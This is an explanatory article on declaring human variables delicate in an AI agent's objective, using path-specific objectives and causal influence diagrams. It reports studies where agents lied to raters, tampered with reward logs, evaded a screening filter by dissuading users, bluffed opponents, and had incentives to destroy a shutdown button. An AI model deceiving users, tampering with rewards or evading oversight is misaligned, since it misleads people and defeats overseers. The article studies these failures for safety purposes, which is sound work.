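# Choosing which human variables to declare delicate in an AI agent's objective

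## What does it mean to declare a human variable delicate?

In AI safety, a delicate variable is a part of the world that is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent (a program that chooses actions) to act in ways that earn more reward, a number it receives for what it does. The reward often comes from people. A recommender system earns it when users click on its suggestions, and a chatbot earns it when raters prefer its answers. Such an agent can raise its reward by serving people better, but also by changing the people or the record of what they said.

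Such an agent's reward depends on four human variables. A belief is what a person takes to be true, including how probable they think something is. A preference is how much a person values an outcome, given what they believe. Approval is the judgement a person expresses about the agent's action or output, such as a rating or a comparison. A reward input is anything that turns human judgement into the number that trains the agent: the stored rating, a sensor, or the data and parameters of a reward model (a program that learns to predict ratings). Much influence on these variables is welcome; a tutor, for example, is supposed to change students' beliefs. So designers can't simply reward the agent for leaving people as they are, and they would struggle to specify which changes are good.

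In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed that designers declare a variable delicate instead of trying to specify what it should look like. They also train the agent on an objective that gives no credit for effects that pass through that variable. Protecting a variable means doing both. The agent may still affect the person, but it no longer gains anything by doing so.

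### Reading an incentive off a graph

The proposal relies on causal influence diagrams, which represent an agent's situation as a graph. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a diagram as a directed graph without cycles, with three kinds of node: the agent's decisions, its utilities (the rewards it maximises), and all other relevant variables. Arrows represent causal influence. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before it decides. No arrow leaves a utility node.

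One of their running examples is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. Stripped to three nodes, its graph contains two routes from decision to reward:

posts → clicks

posts → user's opinion → clicks

The designers want the agent to get clicks directly, by showing posts that suit the user, and not by using polarising posts to change the user's opinions so that the user clicks more, or more predictably.

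An instrumental control incentive is an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so changes its reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, offer a test that makes this precise. Imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the user's opinion, and the other affects the world in every other way. If the choice made with the opinion-only copy changes the expected number of clicks, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. In symbols, there is such an incentive on a variable X, given what the agent observes, if for every optimal policy

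E[ U(X_d) ] ≠ E[ U ]

for some decision d. A policy is a rule that takes the agent from what it observes to what it does. U is the total reward, and U(X_d) is the total reward when X takes the value it would have had under d while the agent's actual decision does its work everywhere else.

Checking whether this can happen doesn't require the numbers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The fuller version of their graph includes the user's opinions from before the agent acted. Those opinions affect clicks, so the agent would do better if it could change them, but no path runs from the posts to them, so there is no incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) had added the requirement that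 the decision be able to affect X because an earlier definition was too broad. Under that definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, whether or not any move could do that.

Under this criterion, a path in the graph means that an incentive is possible, but the graph doesn't show how strong the incentive is or whether the actual numbers produce one. Without a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers, so a designer who can delete the path doesn't have to measure how susceptible users are.

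The definition applies to one decision at a time, so analysing a longer interaction usually means assuming some policy for the agent's later decisions. It also does not count side effects. If every optimal policy shifts the user's opinion in the same direction, but the shift makes no difference to clicks, there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defends a broader notion of an incentive to influence people, which includes some effects that the narrower definition would treat as accidents of optimisation. The disagreement is partly about words. The broader notion is better if "incentive" is meant to cover every systematic push on a person, but the narrower one identifies what a change of objective can remove. The narrower notion is also close to the ordinary idea of acting on purpose. *The Reasons that Agents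 Act* (2024) derives the same path condition for intention, since an agent can only intend an outcome that lies downstream of its decision and upstream of something it values.

### Delicate, robust and stable

Farquhar and his co-authors split the state of the agent's environment into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. Designers are willing to specify a reward for the robust part. For instance, they may know exactly how much to penalize a recommender for the bandwidth its videos use. The delicate part is both subtle, meaning that designers find it hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that intentional action on it can easily turn out badly. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs. If a variable is manipulable but designers know how to reward it properly, they can just write the reward. The combination causes trouble because the agent can then strongly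 influence a variable when nobody can describe well what state it should be in.

Farquhar and colleagues list five reasons why a variable may be subtle:

- *Not ordered.* There may be no well-defined ethical ranking of its values, or it may be wrong to write one into a machine. They put users' beliefs, preferences and political views here.
- *Vague.* A ranking exists, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it.
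- *Unenforceable.* The designers can state what they want and still be unable to make it stick. If Z is the physical device that computes the reward, an agent that has altered the device may also have altered the part that would have punished it for doing so.
- *Illegal.* The law may forbid the reward. An agent with a target for the market price of an asset, and the power to move that price, may be committing market manipulation.
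- *Structural.* Designers may keep a variable out of the agent's hands because of how a larger system divides up its roles. A measure of the agent's performance that some other agent relies on is one case, and a judge who applies the law without regard to the political consequences is a human parallel.

Only the "not ordered" and "vague" cases involve doubt about what would be good. In the other three, the designers may know exactly what they want from the variable, but it may still be better to remove the agent's incentive to influence it. So the argument for protecting a stored rating can be completely different from the argument for protecting a political opinion.

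Leaving Z out of the reward function does not, in general, have the same effect as declaring it delicate. The click reward does not include opinion, but opinion affects clicks, so it still lies on a path from the agent's actions to the reward.

Protecting a variable helps only if the variable is also stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a puzzle box, which is manipulable because the right pressure in the right places opens it, but stable because it survives fumbling or even use as a mallet. They also draw an example from computer security. A website that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their files protects against accidental deletion but not against an intruder, while a secret password would protect against both. Protection is therefore suited to variables that are safe from accidents but vulnerable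 to deliberate manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are pulled in many directions by others. This is a hypothesis, and in a recommender simulation in the same paper, preferences drift even when the recommender has no incentive to change them.

### The path-specific objective

A path-specific objective scores an action as if the delicate variables had taken the values they would have had under a default action. Everything else responds to what the agent actually does. Written out, with the agent's later actions left implicit, the score of an action a is

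score(a) = E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

where ā is the default action and Z_ā is the course that the delicate variable would have taken had the agent done ā. The ordinary objective is E[ U(a, Z_a) ], in which the delicate variable follows from the action under evaluation. The whole proposal lies in that change of subscript.

The formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on path-specific effects, which researchers, particularly in medicine, use to measure how much of a treatment's effect travels along particular causal routes. The effect of a compared with ā, along the permitted routes only, is U(a, Z_ā) minus U(ā, Z_ā). The subtracted term is the same for every candidate action, so the agent can ignore it when choosing among them.

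In an invented example, the recommender can show a balanced post or a polarising one. The balanced post earns 5 clicks today and leaves the user's opinion unchanged, and the user clicks 5 times tomorrow. The polarising post earns 4 clicks today but makes the user angry, and the angry user clicks 9 times tomorrow. The ordinary objective scores the balanced post 10 and the polarising post 13, so the agent shows the polarising post. The path-specific objective counts tomorrow's clicks as if the agent had taken a default action, here one that leaves the user's opinion unchanged. Tomorrow's clicks then count as 5 whichever post the agent shows. The balanced post still scores 10, but the polarising post scores 4 + 5 = 9, so the agent no longer gains by making the user angry.

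The objective corresponds to deleting arrows from the graph. From the present step onwards, every arrow into Z from the agent's actions or from the robust state S is removed. If the arrows from S remained, the agent could influence opinion indirectly, for example by first changing how long the user stays on the site. The arrows out of Z remain, so opinion still affects clicks and the agent still takes account of the user's opinion. Once no path runs from the action to Z, the criterion of Everitt, Carey and colleagues rules out an instrumental control incentive on Z.

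The score describes a world that nobody can observe, one in which the agent did a while the user's opinion developed as if the agent had done ā. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, except for effects within a single time step, no experiment can determine these quantities. Designers can run both courses of events in a simulator and combine them. For a real system they have to approximate the score, and the paper describes three ways to do so.

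The most principled option is to name a trusted policy, simulate how Z would develop under it, and use the simulated result. For a recommender, the trusted policy might be to suggest items at random. This requires a model good enough to run the entire system forward under a policy that nobody has deployed. Without such a model, designers can write a rule, leaving out the agent, for how Z tends to change from one step to the next. For example, a designer who believes that tastes deepen slowly with age could build that into the rule. The crudest option is to hold Z at a fixed value, such as its current one. This requires only a record of Z's starting value, and it is reasonable when Z wouldn't have moved much.

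In all three, the estimate of Z must not depend, even indirectly, on anything downstream of the action it helps to score. If designers scored Monday's posts using opinions they surveyed on Tuesday, Monday's posts could affect the reward by changing those opinions, and the agent would again have an incentive to change them. If the estimate is poor, the agent will act on an inaccurate picture of the user and may serve the real one badly. But as long as the restriction holds, the agent gains no reward from changing the real user, because the estimate stays the same whatever the agent does.

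### The ice-cream example

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the objective with a small problem. An agent's task is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way gets it there late, for a small reward, and the short way gets it there in time, for a large one. However, a person is standing in the short path, next to a river, and the agent can push them in. The delicate variable is the person's position, which has two possible values.

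| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Push | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

The standard agent pushes, takes the short path and collects 10. That is the highest total available, so its training has not failed.

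For the protected agent, the designers use the fixed-value default, so they score every action as if the person stayed on the path. Under that assumption, pushing the person scores 0 and doesn't clear the short path, so taking the short path also scores 0. The agent takes the long path, which scores 1.

A designer who measured success by reward alone would consider the protected agent a failure, because it scores 1 and the standard agent scores 10. The paper also gives a corrected score, which includes a penalty of 11 that the original reward left out, for pushing somebody into a river. On that score the standard agent gets 10 − 11 = −1 and the protected agent still gets 1. The paper acknowledges that putting this penalty into the reward from the start would also have prevented the push. The missing term is obvious in this example, but the objective is meant for cases where nobody can write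 the term down. In those cases, designers should expect the protected agent to get a low reward, since the reward doesn't cover everything they care about.

If the person slips and falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, even though it would not push the person in. At the agent's next decision, the present value of the delicate variable is "in the river", and the fixed-value default holds it there, so the short path now scores 10. This is consistent with the refusal to push because the objective removes the influence of the agent's present and future actions on the person's position, but not the influence of that position on what the agent can achieve. Each decision also starts from the current state of the world, however it came about. The protected agent therefore adapts to changes in a delicate variable that come from elsewhere, but won't engineer them.

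The agent adapts in the same way to its own mistakes. Farquhar and his co-authors also ran a fallible version that takes a random action 10 per cent of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person in without having chosen to. That agent averages 1.43 on the ordinary reward, because it sometimes finds the short path open, and 0.9 on the corrected score. Since each push loses 11 points, the gap implies roughly one push in every twenty runs. An agent that kept to the long path even after an accidental push would do worse on the corrected score, because it would lose the points for the push and gain nothing from the open path. It may be unsettling that the agent walks past a person in the water to reach an ice cream, but it does so because the reward includes nothing for rescue, and protecting the person's position doesn't add that.

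### Removing, penalising and forbidding

Designers who worry about an AI agent's influence on people can remove the reward for influence, penalise influence, or forbid it. Declaring a human variable delicate only removes the reward. People easily confuse the three approaches because they all produce the same behaviour in the simplest cases.

The three approaches differ when an action that shifts the delicate variable is also attractive for another reason. Suppose the polarising post in the earlier example earns 6 clicks today instead of 4. The protected agent now compares 6 + 5 = 11 with 10 and shows the polarising post. It gets no credit for the extra clicks an angry user would add tomorrow, but today's clicks are enough to favour the post, and the user ends up angry as a side effect. An agent with a penalty for shifting opinion compares 15 minus the penalty with 10, so it avoids the post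 only if the penalty is above 5. An agent under a prohibition doesn't show the post, however many clicks it would earn.

A penalty can restrain influence that the agent has other reasons to exert, which protection cannot do, but it also creates a problem that protection avoids. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues draw the graph for an agent that is penalised whenever the user's preferences depart from what they would have been under some safe baseline. Because the penalty is part of the reward and depends on the preferences, a directed path still runs from the agent's action through the preferences to the reward. The agent therefore still has an incentive to control the preferences, but now it wants to steer them towards the baseline. Ward and colleagues summarise the contrast as "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives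 don't try to influence". If the user begins to develop an interest that the baseline did not foresee, the agent gains by discouraging it. In the ice-cream world, an agent penalised whenever the person was off the path would have a reason to stop them going for a swim. The charge of 11 is different, because it falls on the push itself and not on where the person ends up.

Penalties work up to a point. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. The reward added together three scores for how well the items users picked suited their current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under a random recommender. In effect, the last two scores penalized the recommender for any gap between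 the users it produced and the users it might have left alone. Without those two scores, a recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 by users' current preferences and −0.08 by their original ones, because it had moved them to tastes that were easy to satisfy. With them, it scored 5.28 and 6.21. These results are for artificial users with dynamics borrowed from econometrics, in an environment the experimenters designed to reward manipulation.

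The two extra scores resemble path-specific objectives, one with a fixed-value default and the other with a trusted-policy default. But Carroll and colleagues kept the ordinary engagement score in the sum, and they scored the items that already-influenced users had chosen. Both features leave the path through preferences open. They also say that they do not want a system that works to keep preferences static, which a penalty for leaving the original preferences would encourage if designers relied on it alone.

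Forbidding influence is a different kind of intervention because it limits which policies the agent may adopt without changing the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues mention work by Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) on how to choose a policy subject to constraints on path-specific effects. A designer could use such a method to keep a recommender's effect on opinion below some limit, and training would then pick the best policy that complies. The limit would apply whether the influence was a means to clicks or a by-product of them. But to set the limit, the designer has to decide how much influence is too much, which for a subtle variable is close to the question they were trying to avoid.

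Protection cannot guarantee what a prohibition would demand, even when the designers get the graph and the default right. One reason is side effects. Another is that an agent's behaviour may not come only from its reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same path criterion to analyse a training method for language-model agents. The method rewards each step on its own, using an overseer's forecast of the step's usefulness instead of its actual consequences, so that no path runs from an action to the rewards of later steps. *MONA* proves that this removes the agent's incentive to control those later rewards, but notes that the agent may try to control them anyway. A developer might have instilled a character in the model through another part of its training, and that character could favour schemes that the reward does not encourage.

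Designers can combine the remedies, but doing so does not always preserve the advantages of each. Ward and colleagues note that path-specific objectives do not address feedback loops such as echo chambers, which can form without anyone intending them, and that a penalty might help. But adding the penalty would put the delicate variable back on a path to the reward, which would restore some of the incentive to control the user.

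## How does the choice of variable change what the agent is rewarded for?

Protecting one variable leaves the rest of the reward in place, so the agent turns to whatever still earns reward. An invented example with small numbers illustrates this for beliefs, preferences, approval and reward inputs together.

An assistant helps a traveller book a train. She rates it afterwards, a log stores her rating, and the stored number is the assistant's reward:

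R = S + B×P + T

S is the quality of the seat, which is ordinary service and doesn't need protection. B is the traveller's belief about the chance that the train will be punctual, and P is her preference for punctuality, measured by how much it matters to her. Her approval, V, is the rating she actually gives, where V = S + B×P. The reward input T is an error in the log, which is zero unless something alters the record. The recorded reward is therefore R = V + T.

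By default, S = 2, B = 0.5, P = 10 and T = 0, so R = 7. The train's true chance of being on time is 0.8, so the traveller is too pessimistic. The assistant has five other options, each changing one variable. It can show her the punctuality record, tell her that the train is never late, play up the misery of late arrivals until she cares more about them, alter the log, or book a better seat. In the table, each column after the first score gives the result when the designers hold the named variables at their defaults.

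| Action | Nothing protected | B protected | P protected | V protected | T protected | B, P and T protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Inform (B = 0.8) | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Lie (B = 1) | 12 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Reshape her taste (P = 16) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Alter the log (T = 6) | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Better seat (S = 4) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
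| Highest score | alter the log | alter the log | alter the log | alter the log | lie | better seat |

### What the assistant does in each case

With nothing protected, the agent earns the least reward for the better seat, although it is the only one of the five actions that improves the journey itself. Judged by the true chance of punctuality and her original taste, the trip is worth 12 with the better seat and 10 with any other action. Accurate information may still help her a great deal, for instance if she has a connection to plan, but R includes that help only to the extent that it raises her rating.

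Lying gives a higher reward than informing because R rises with B and the formula doesn't include the true chance of 0.8. Informing her raises R here only because the truth is good news. If the train were punctual 30 per cent of the time, informing her would lower R to 5, below the default, while lying would still give 12.

Language models trained on feedback have behaved similarly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a booking assistant on ratings from simulated users. The booking tool failed, but the users could not see this and tended to give the assistant lower ratings if it mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. *RLHS* (2025) reports that, in a simulated marketplace, satisfaction ratings rose during training on immediate feedback while the real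 usefulness of the advice fell below zero. In one case, the model falsely claimed that a product had 8K resolution.

If the designers protect B, informing and lying both score 7, so the assistant has no incentive to deceive the traveller or to correct her. It is also no longer penalised for giving bad news, since telling her that the chance is only 0.3 scores 7 as well. Scoring beliefs for accuracy would make informing score higher than lying, provided the designers knew the truth themselves. But this assistant neither informs nor lies, because altering the log still earns 13.

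Protecting P removes only the reward for changing the traveller's taste. Lying still earns a reward of 12, so the assistant can still gain by misleading her about whether she will get what she wants.

Protecting V gives the worst result in the table. The seat, the information, the lie and the change of taste all reach the reward through her rating, so all four fall to 7. Altering the log bypasses her rating and keeps its 13. The protected agent now has no reason to do anything except tamper. (Decoupled approval, which rewards an agent using approval of some action other than the one it took, is a less drastic way to protect the same variable.)

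Protecting T removes the reward for tampering, and the assistant lies instead.

The designers have to protect B, P and T together to make the better seat the best action. Leaving out any one of them leaves an action that scores at least 10. Protecting V instead of B and P doesn't work, because that also removes the credit for the seat. The drawback of protecting all three is that informing the traveller scores no more than the default.

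This answer depends on the numbers. If the assistant could raise P only to 12, reshaping her taste would score 8, and the designers could leave P unprotected without changing the outcome. They could not have learned this from the graph alone, because a graph can only rule incentives out, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out.

Agents outside this example have also switched to another way of earning reward when the first was blocked. Williams and colleagues tried to stop their booking assistant from lying by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, screen the training conversations and discard the harmful ones. The assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which was harder for the screening model to detect. Although the users were simulated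 and filtering training data differs from using a path-specific objective, the case gives designers a reason to work out which action would earn the agent the next-highest reward before they remove the reward for the best one.

### Good and bad paths go together

Protection removes every path that runs through the variable, whether the influence along it is good or bad. This follows directly from the substitution in the objective. If an action changes only B, its protected score is

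S + 0.5×P + T

whatever the new B happens to be. Whether the traveller's belief is true depends on how B compares with the train's real record, but the new B has already dropped out of the score before anyone could make that comparison. The same goes for P, where reshaping her taste by argument and by relentless advertising would score alike.

Protecting a variable also removes credit for changing any earlier variable, but only to the extent that the earlier variable affects the reward through the protected one. Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. If a designer protected attendance, the lecturer would still get credit for the direct effect. In the travel example, belief, taste and seat affect the reward only through approval, so protecting V removes the credit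 for changing any of them.

Most real actions change several variables at once, and the agent still gets rewarded for changing the unprotected ones. Without protection, an assistant that books the better seat and also lies about the train scores 14. With B protected, it scores 9, the same as if it had booked the seat and told the truth. It therefore still has a reason to book the seat, but no reason either to lie or to avoid lying.

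When an action changes both B and P, the gain in reward can't be divided into a separate share for each, because the reward multiplies the two. Suppose a sales pitch convinces the traveller that the train is never late and also makes her care more about punctuality, so that B = 1 and P = 16. The reward is then 18, which is 11 above the default. Protecting B lowers the reward to 10, a loss of 8, and protecting P lowers it to 12, a loss of 6. The two losses add up to 14, which is 3 more than the pitch gained. That surplus of 3 is the part of the gain that needs both changes, the extra 0.5 of belief multiplied by the extra 6 of taste, and either protection removes it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) makes the general point that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models but need not do so elsewhere. Designers therefore can't find out how much of an agent's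 reward comes from manipulation by measuring each variable separately and adding the results.

### The value at which designers hold a variable

The product also means that a seemingly harmless choice of default can change how much the agent gains from actions that have nothing to do with the protected variable. Suppose the designers protect B by holding it at what the traveller would have believed under the default. Reshaping her taste then gains 6 times that value of B, while the better seat always gains 2. With B held at 0.5, reshaping wins by 3 to 2. If B were held at 0.2 instead, reshaping would gain only 1.2, and the better seat would win. If the default were that the assistant always shows the punctuality record, B would be held at 0.8 and reshaping would gain 4.8.

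An action can even lose all its credit if its benefit depends on the protected variable changing. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin intake is held at its usual level of zero, the drug appears to have no direct effect, but if it is held at some positive dose, the drug works. A designer who protected the patient's aspirin intake would have to choose between these two defaults, and the agent would have a reason to prescribe the drug only under the second.

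Another possibility is to hold the variable at whatever value the agent's own behaviour tends to produce. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, an early statement of the approach that credits the idea to Chris Olah, works through a case of this kind. A machine can

- shut down at once,
- press its own shutdown button and then shut down,
- make 10 paperclips, after which somebody presses the button, or
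- destroy the button and make 9 paperclips.

The machine scores one point per paperclip while the button is unpressed. If somebody has pressed it, the machine scores nothing for making paperclips, 10 for shutting down at once, and 5 for pressing the button before shutting down.

Ignoring the effect through the button removes the agent's reason to destroy it. With the button's state held fixed, making 9 paperclips never scores more than making 10. But no single action is now optimal. Shutting down leaves the button unpressed, in which case the agent should have made paperclips, while making paperclips leads to the button being pressed, in which case it should have shut down. The only stable solution is to choose between the two actions with equal probability. This odd result comes from letting the default follow the agent's own policy. Farquhar and colleagues advise against defaults that depend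 on the policy being trained, because the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer apply.

### When nothing is left to reward

If the designers protect V and T together, every action in the table scores 7. This is the bottleneck result. When all directed paths from the action to the reward pass through the protected variables Z, and the designers hold Z at values that don't depend on the action, the reward no longer depends on the action either:

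R(a, Z_ā) = R(ā, Z_ā) for every action a.

The objective is a constant, so every policy is optimal, including one that always lies. Reinforcement learning works by comparing how much reward different actions bring, and here they all bring the same amount. An agent trained this way would keep whatever habits it started with.

Whether a set of variables forms a bottleneck depends on what the agent can do. If the assistant cannot book seats and can only talk to the traveller or change the log, protecting B, P and T gives 7 in every remaining row. Protecting these variables therefore leaves a purely informational assistant with no useful job, even though it left the booking assistant with one. A tutor would be in the same position if its designers protected its students' beliefs.

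*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests both situations in a pair of small games. In the first, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. An opponent sees only whether the player defends or retreats, and wants to attack only if the player is weak. The player earns 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 point for the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak player gets 2 points by bluffing and 1 by retreating, so it learns to bluff when the opponent's decision isn't protected. When the experimenters removed the path through that decision from the objective, only the point for the suitable move counted, and the weak player learned to retreat.

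In the second game, the agent sees a number and sends a report to another player, who bets on the number. The agent usually profits from a correct bet, but one time in ten it profits more from a particular wrong one. All its points come through the other player's bet, so once the experimenters cut that path, no report could earn more than any other, and the agent learned nothing.

Sahbane and colleagues also tried a shield, a monitor that checks each new policy for deception and lets the agent adopt only those that pass. With the shield, the agent found the best honest policy in both games. This worked because the experimenters had a formal test of deception, which nobody has for most delicate variables. The method also relied on starting from a policy they knew to be safe and on games small enough to test every possible situation.

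### When information changes taste

The example has so far treated belief and preference as separate, but what people learn often changes what they care about. Suppose that the traveller, once she expects the train to be reliable, starts to arrange her day around it and so comes to care more about punctuality. The graph then has an extra arrow, from B to P:

action → belief → approval

action → belief → preference → approval

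For example, suppose P = 10 + 10×(B − 0.5) unless the assistant changes her taste directly. Informing her raises B to 0.8 and P to 13, while lying to her raises B to 1 and P to 15.

| Action | Nothing protected | P protected | B protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 12.4 | 10 | 7 |
| Lie | 17 | 12 | 7 |
| Reshape her taste directly | 10 | 7 | 10 |

Informing her now gains 5.4 over the default. Of this, 3 comes from the higher chance of punctuality, valued according to her old taste, and 2.4 comes from the change in her taste. Protecting P removes the 2.4, so the assistant gets no credit for what the information does to her preferences, but it still gets the 3 for the direct effect of her belief on her approval. Protecting B removes both amounts, because both depend on changing her belief, but the assistant is still rewarded for influencing her taste directly.

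The designers can't simply keep the new arrow to reward a change of taste that comes from better information, because lying works through the same arrow and earns the agent more, 5 points compared with 2.4.

The arrow also makes the protected score harder to estimate. To score informing with P protected, the designers must combine the traveller's belief after seeing the record with the taste she would have had if she had never seen it. Pearl considers a graph of this shape and notes that data can't identify the effect that travels only along the route from action to belief to preference to outcome, even when no hidden common causes link the variables. Protecting P requires separating that effect from the rest. Under a criterion that Farquhar and colleagues take from Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, the problem arises wherever the action affects a variable from which one route to the reward stays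 open and another is cut. Here that variable is the traveller's belief. The example avoids the problem because it assumes a formula for taste. For a real traveller, the designers would need a model of how her tastes follow from her beliefs.

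## What happens when beliefs are protected?

In the travel example, protecting the traveller's belief removes the assistant's reward for lying about the train and for misleading her in subtler ways, such as showing her only the months when the line ran well, or telling her not to worry when the assistant has no idea. The designers don't have to catch the lie or decide how selective true figures must be to count as misleading.

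Protecting beliefs also removes the agent's reward for any help that works by changing what someone believes, such as warning them that two medicines don't mix or answering most questions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a change from a person's starting state isn't necessarily harmful, since a news recommender changes its users' beliefs by keeping them informed. If its designers protected those beliefs, the recommender would have no more reason to show an accurate report than a misleading one that attracted as many clicks.

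### Help that survives

When beliefs are protected, an agent still has an incentive to give help that earns reward without changing anyone's beliefs, such as booking a better seat or repairing a program. But an agent can often choose between telling a person something and acting on it itself, and protection then favours acting.

Suppose an assistant that looks after a shop's website finds a security hole. If it warns the owner, she closes the hole in a way that suits the shop, and the result is worth 4. If it patches the hole without telling her, it has to guess what she needs, and the result is worth 3. An ordinary objective favours the warning. If the designers protect the owner's beliefs, they score the warning as if she had learned nothing from it and left the hole open, so the warning scores 0 and the silent patch still scores 3. The assistant therefore patches the hole silently, and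 the owner ends up with a slightly worse website and less say over it.

When human beliefs are protected, the agent also has no reason to prepare people for later tasks. It still takes account of what people already know, so it might leave the harder part of a shared task to an experienced programmer. But it gains nothing by teaching a beginner enough to take that part on.

Designers can recover some of the lost help by rewarding the answer itself. If a checker compares the assistant's reply with a known answer, the reward depends on the text and not on what the user makes of it, so the assistant still has a reason to answer correctly. This works for much ordinary question-answering, but it gives the assistant no reason to explain the answer so that this particular user can follow it, because the checker's score is the same whether or not she does. And if the checker is a person whom a fluent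 wrong answer could fool, the reward depends on the checker's belief, and the designers face the original problem with the checker in place of the user.

### When a false belief counts as deception

Deception is narrower than causing a false belief, since people also mislead each other by accident. Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli proposed a definition for causal graphs in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, one agent deceives another about a claim if

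- it intentionally causes the other's decision,
- the other falsely believes the claim, and
- it does not believe the claim itself.

The definition refers only to behaviour, so researchers can apply it to a program without examining its internals. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if some other policy would have served it just as well if that outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

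Sahbane and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a war game where a weak player can bluff by defending. This bluff meets all three conditions. The opponent stays away, as it would if it had seen that the player was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the player was weak. The weak player prefers to retreat and would do so if the opponent were certain to stay away, so its purpose in defending is to keep the opponent away. The player also knows that it is weak.

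A path-specific objective removes the intention, one of the three conditions for deception. But an honest adviser also intends to cause the other person's decision. Honesty differs from deception only in whether the belief is true and whether the speaker shares it, and protecting the belief takes neither into account. Sahbane and colleagues therefore warn that the method stops an agent from persuading, teaching or coordinating with people as well as from deceiving them.

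Protection also doesn't ensure that the other party ends up with a true belief. The protected player in the war game revealed its weakness only because weak players preferred retreating. If weak players also earned their extra point by defending, the protected player would always defend, and the opponent would take it to be strong and be wrong one time in ten. This isn't deception by the definition, because the player doesn't defend in order to influence anyone, but the opponent is as mistaken as it was when the player was bluffing.

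### How far AI can move people

The more AI systems can change what people think, the more harm protecting beliefs prevents and the more help it sacrifices. Recent trials have found that AI systems can have large effects on people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

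| Human persuaders | Number | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, while the others use pooled data from all three. The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 per cent.

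The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the experimenters limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

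Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation may therefore matter little in the long run, but many people talk to the same assistant every day, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

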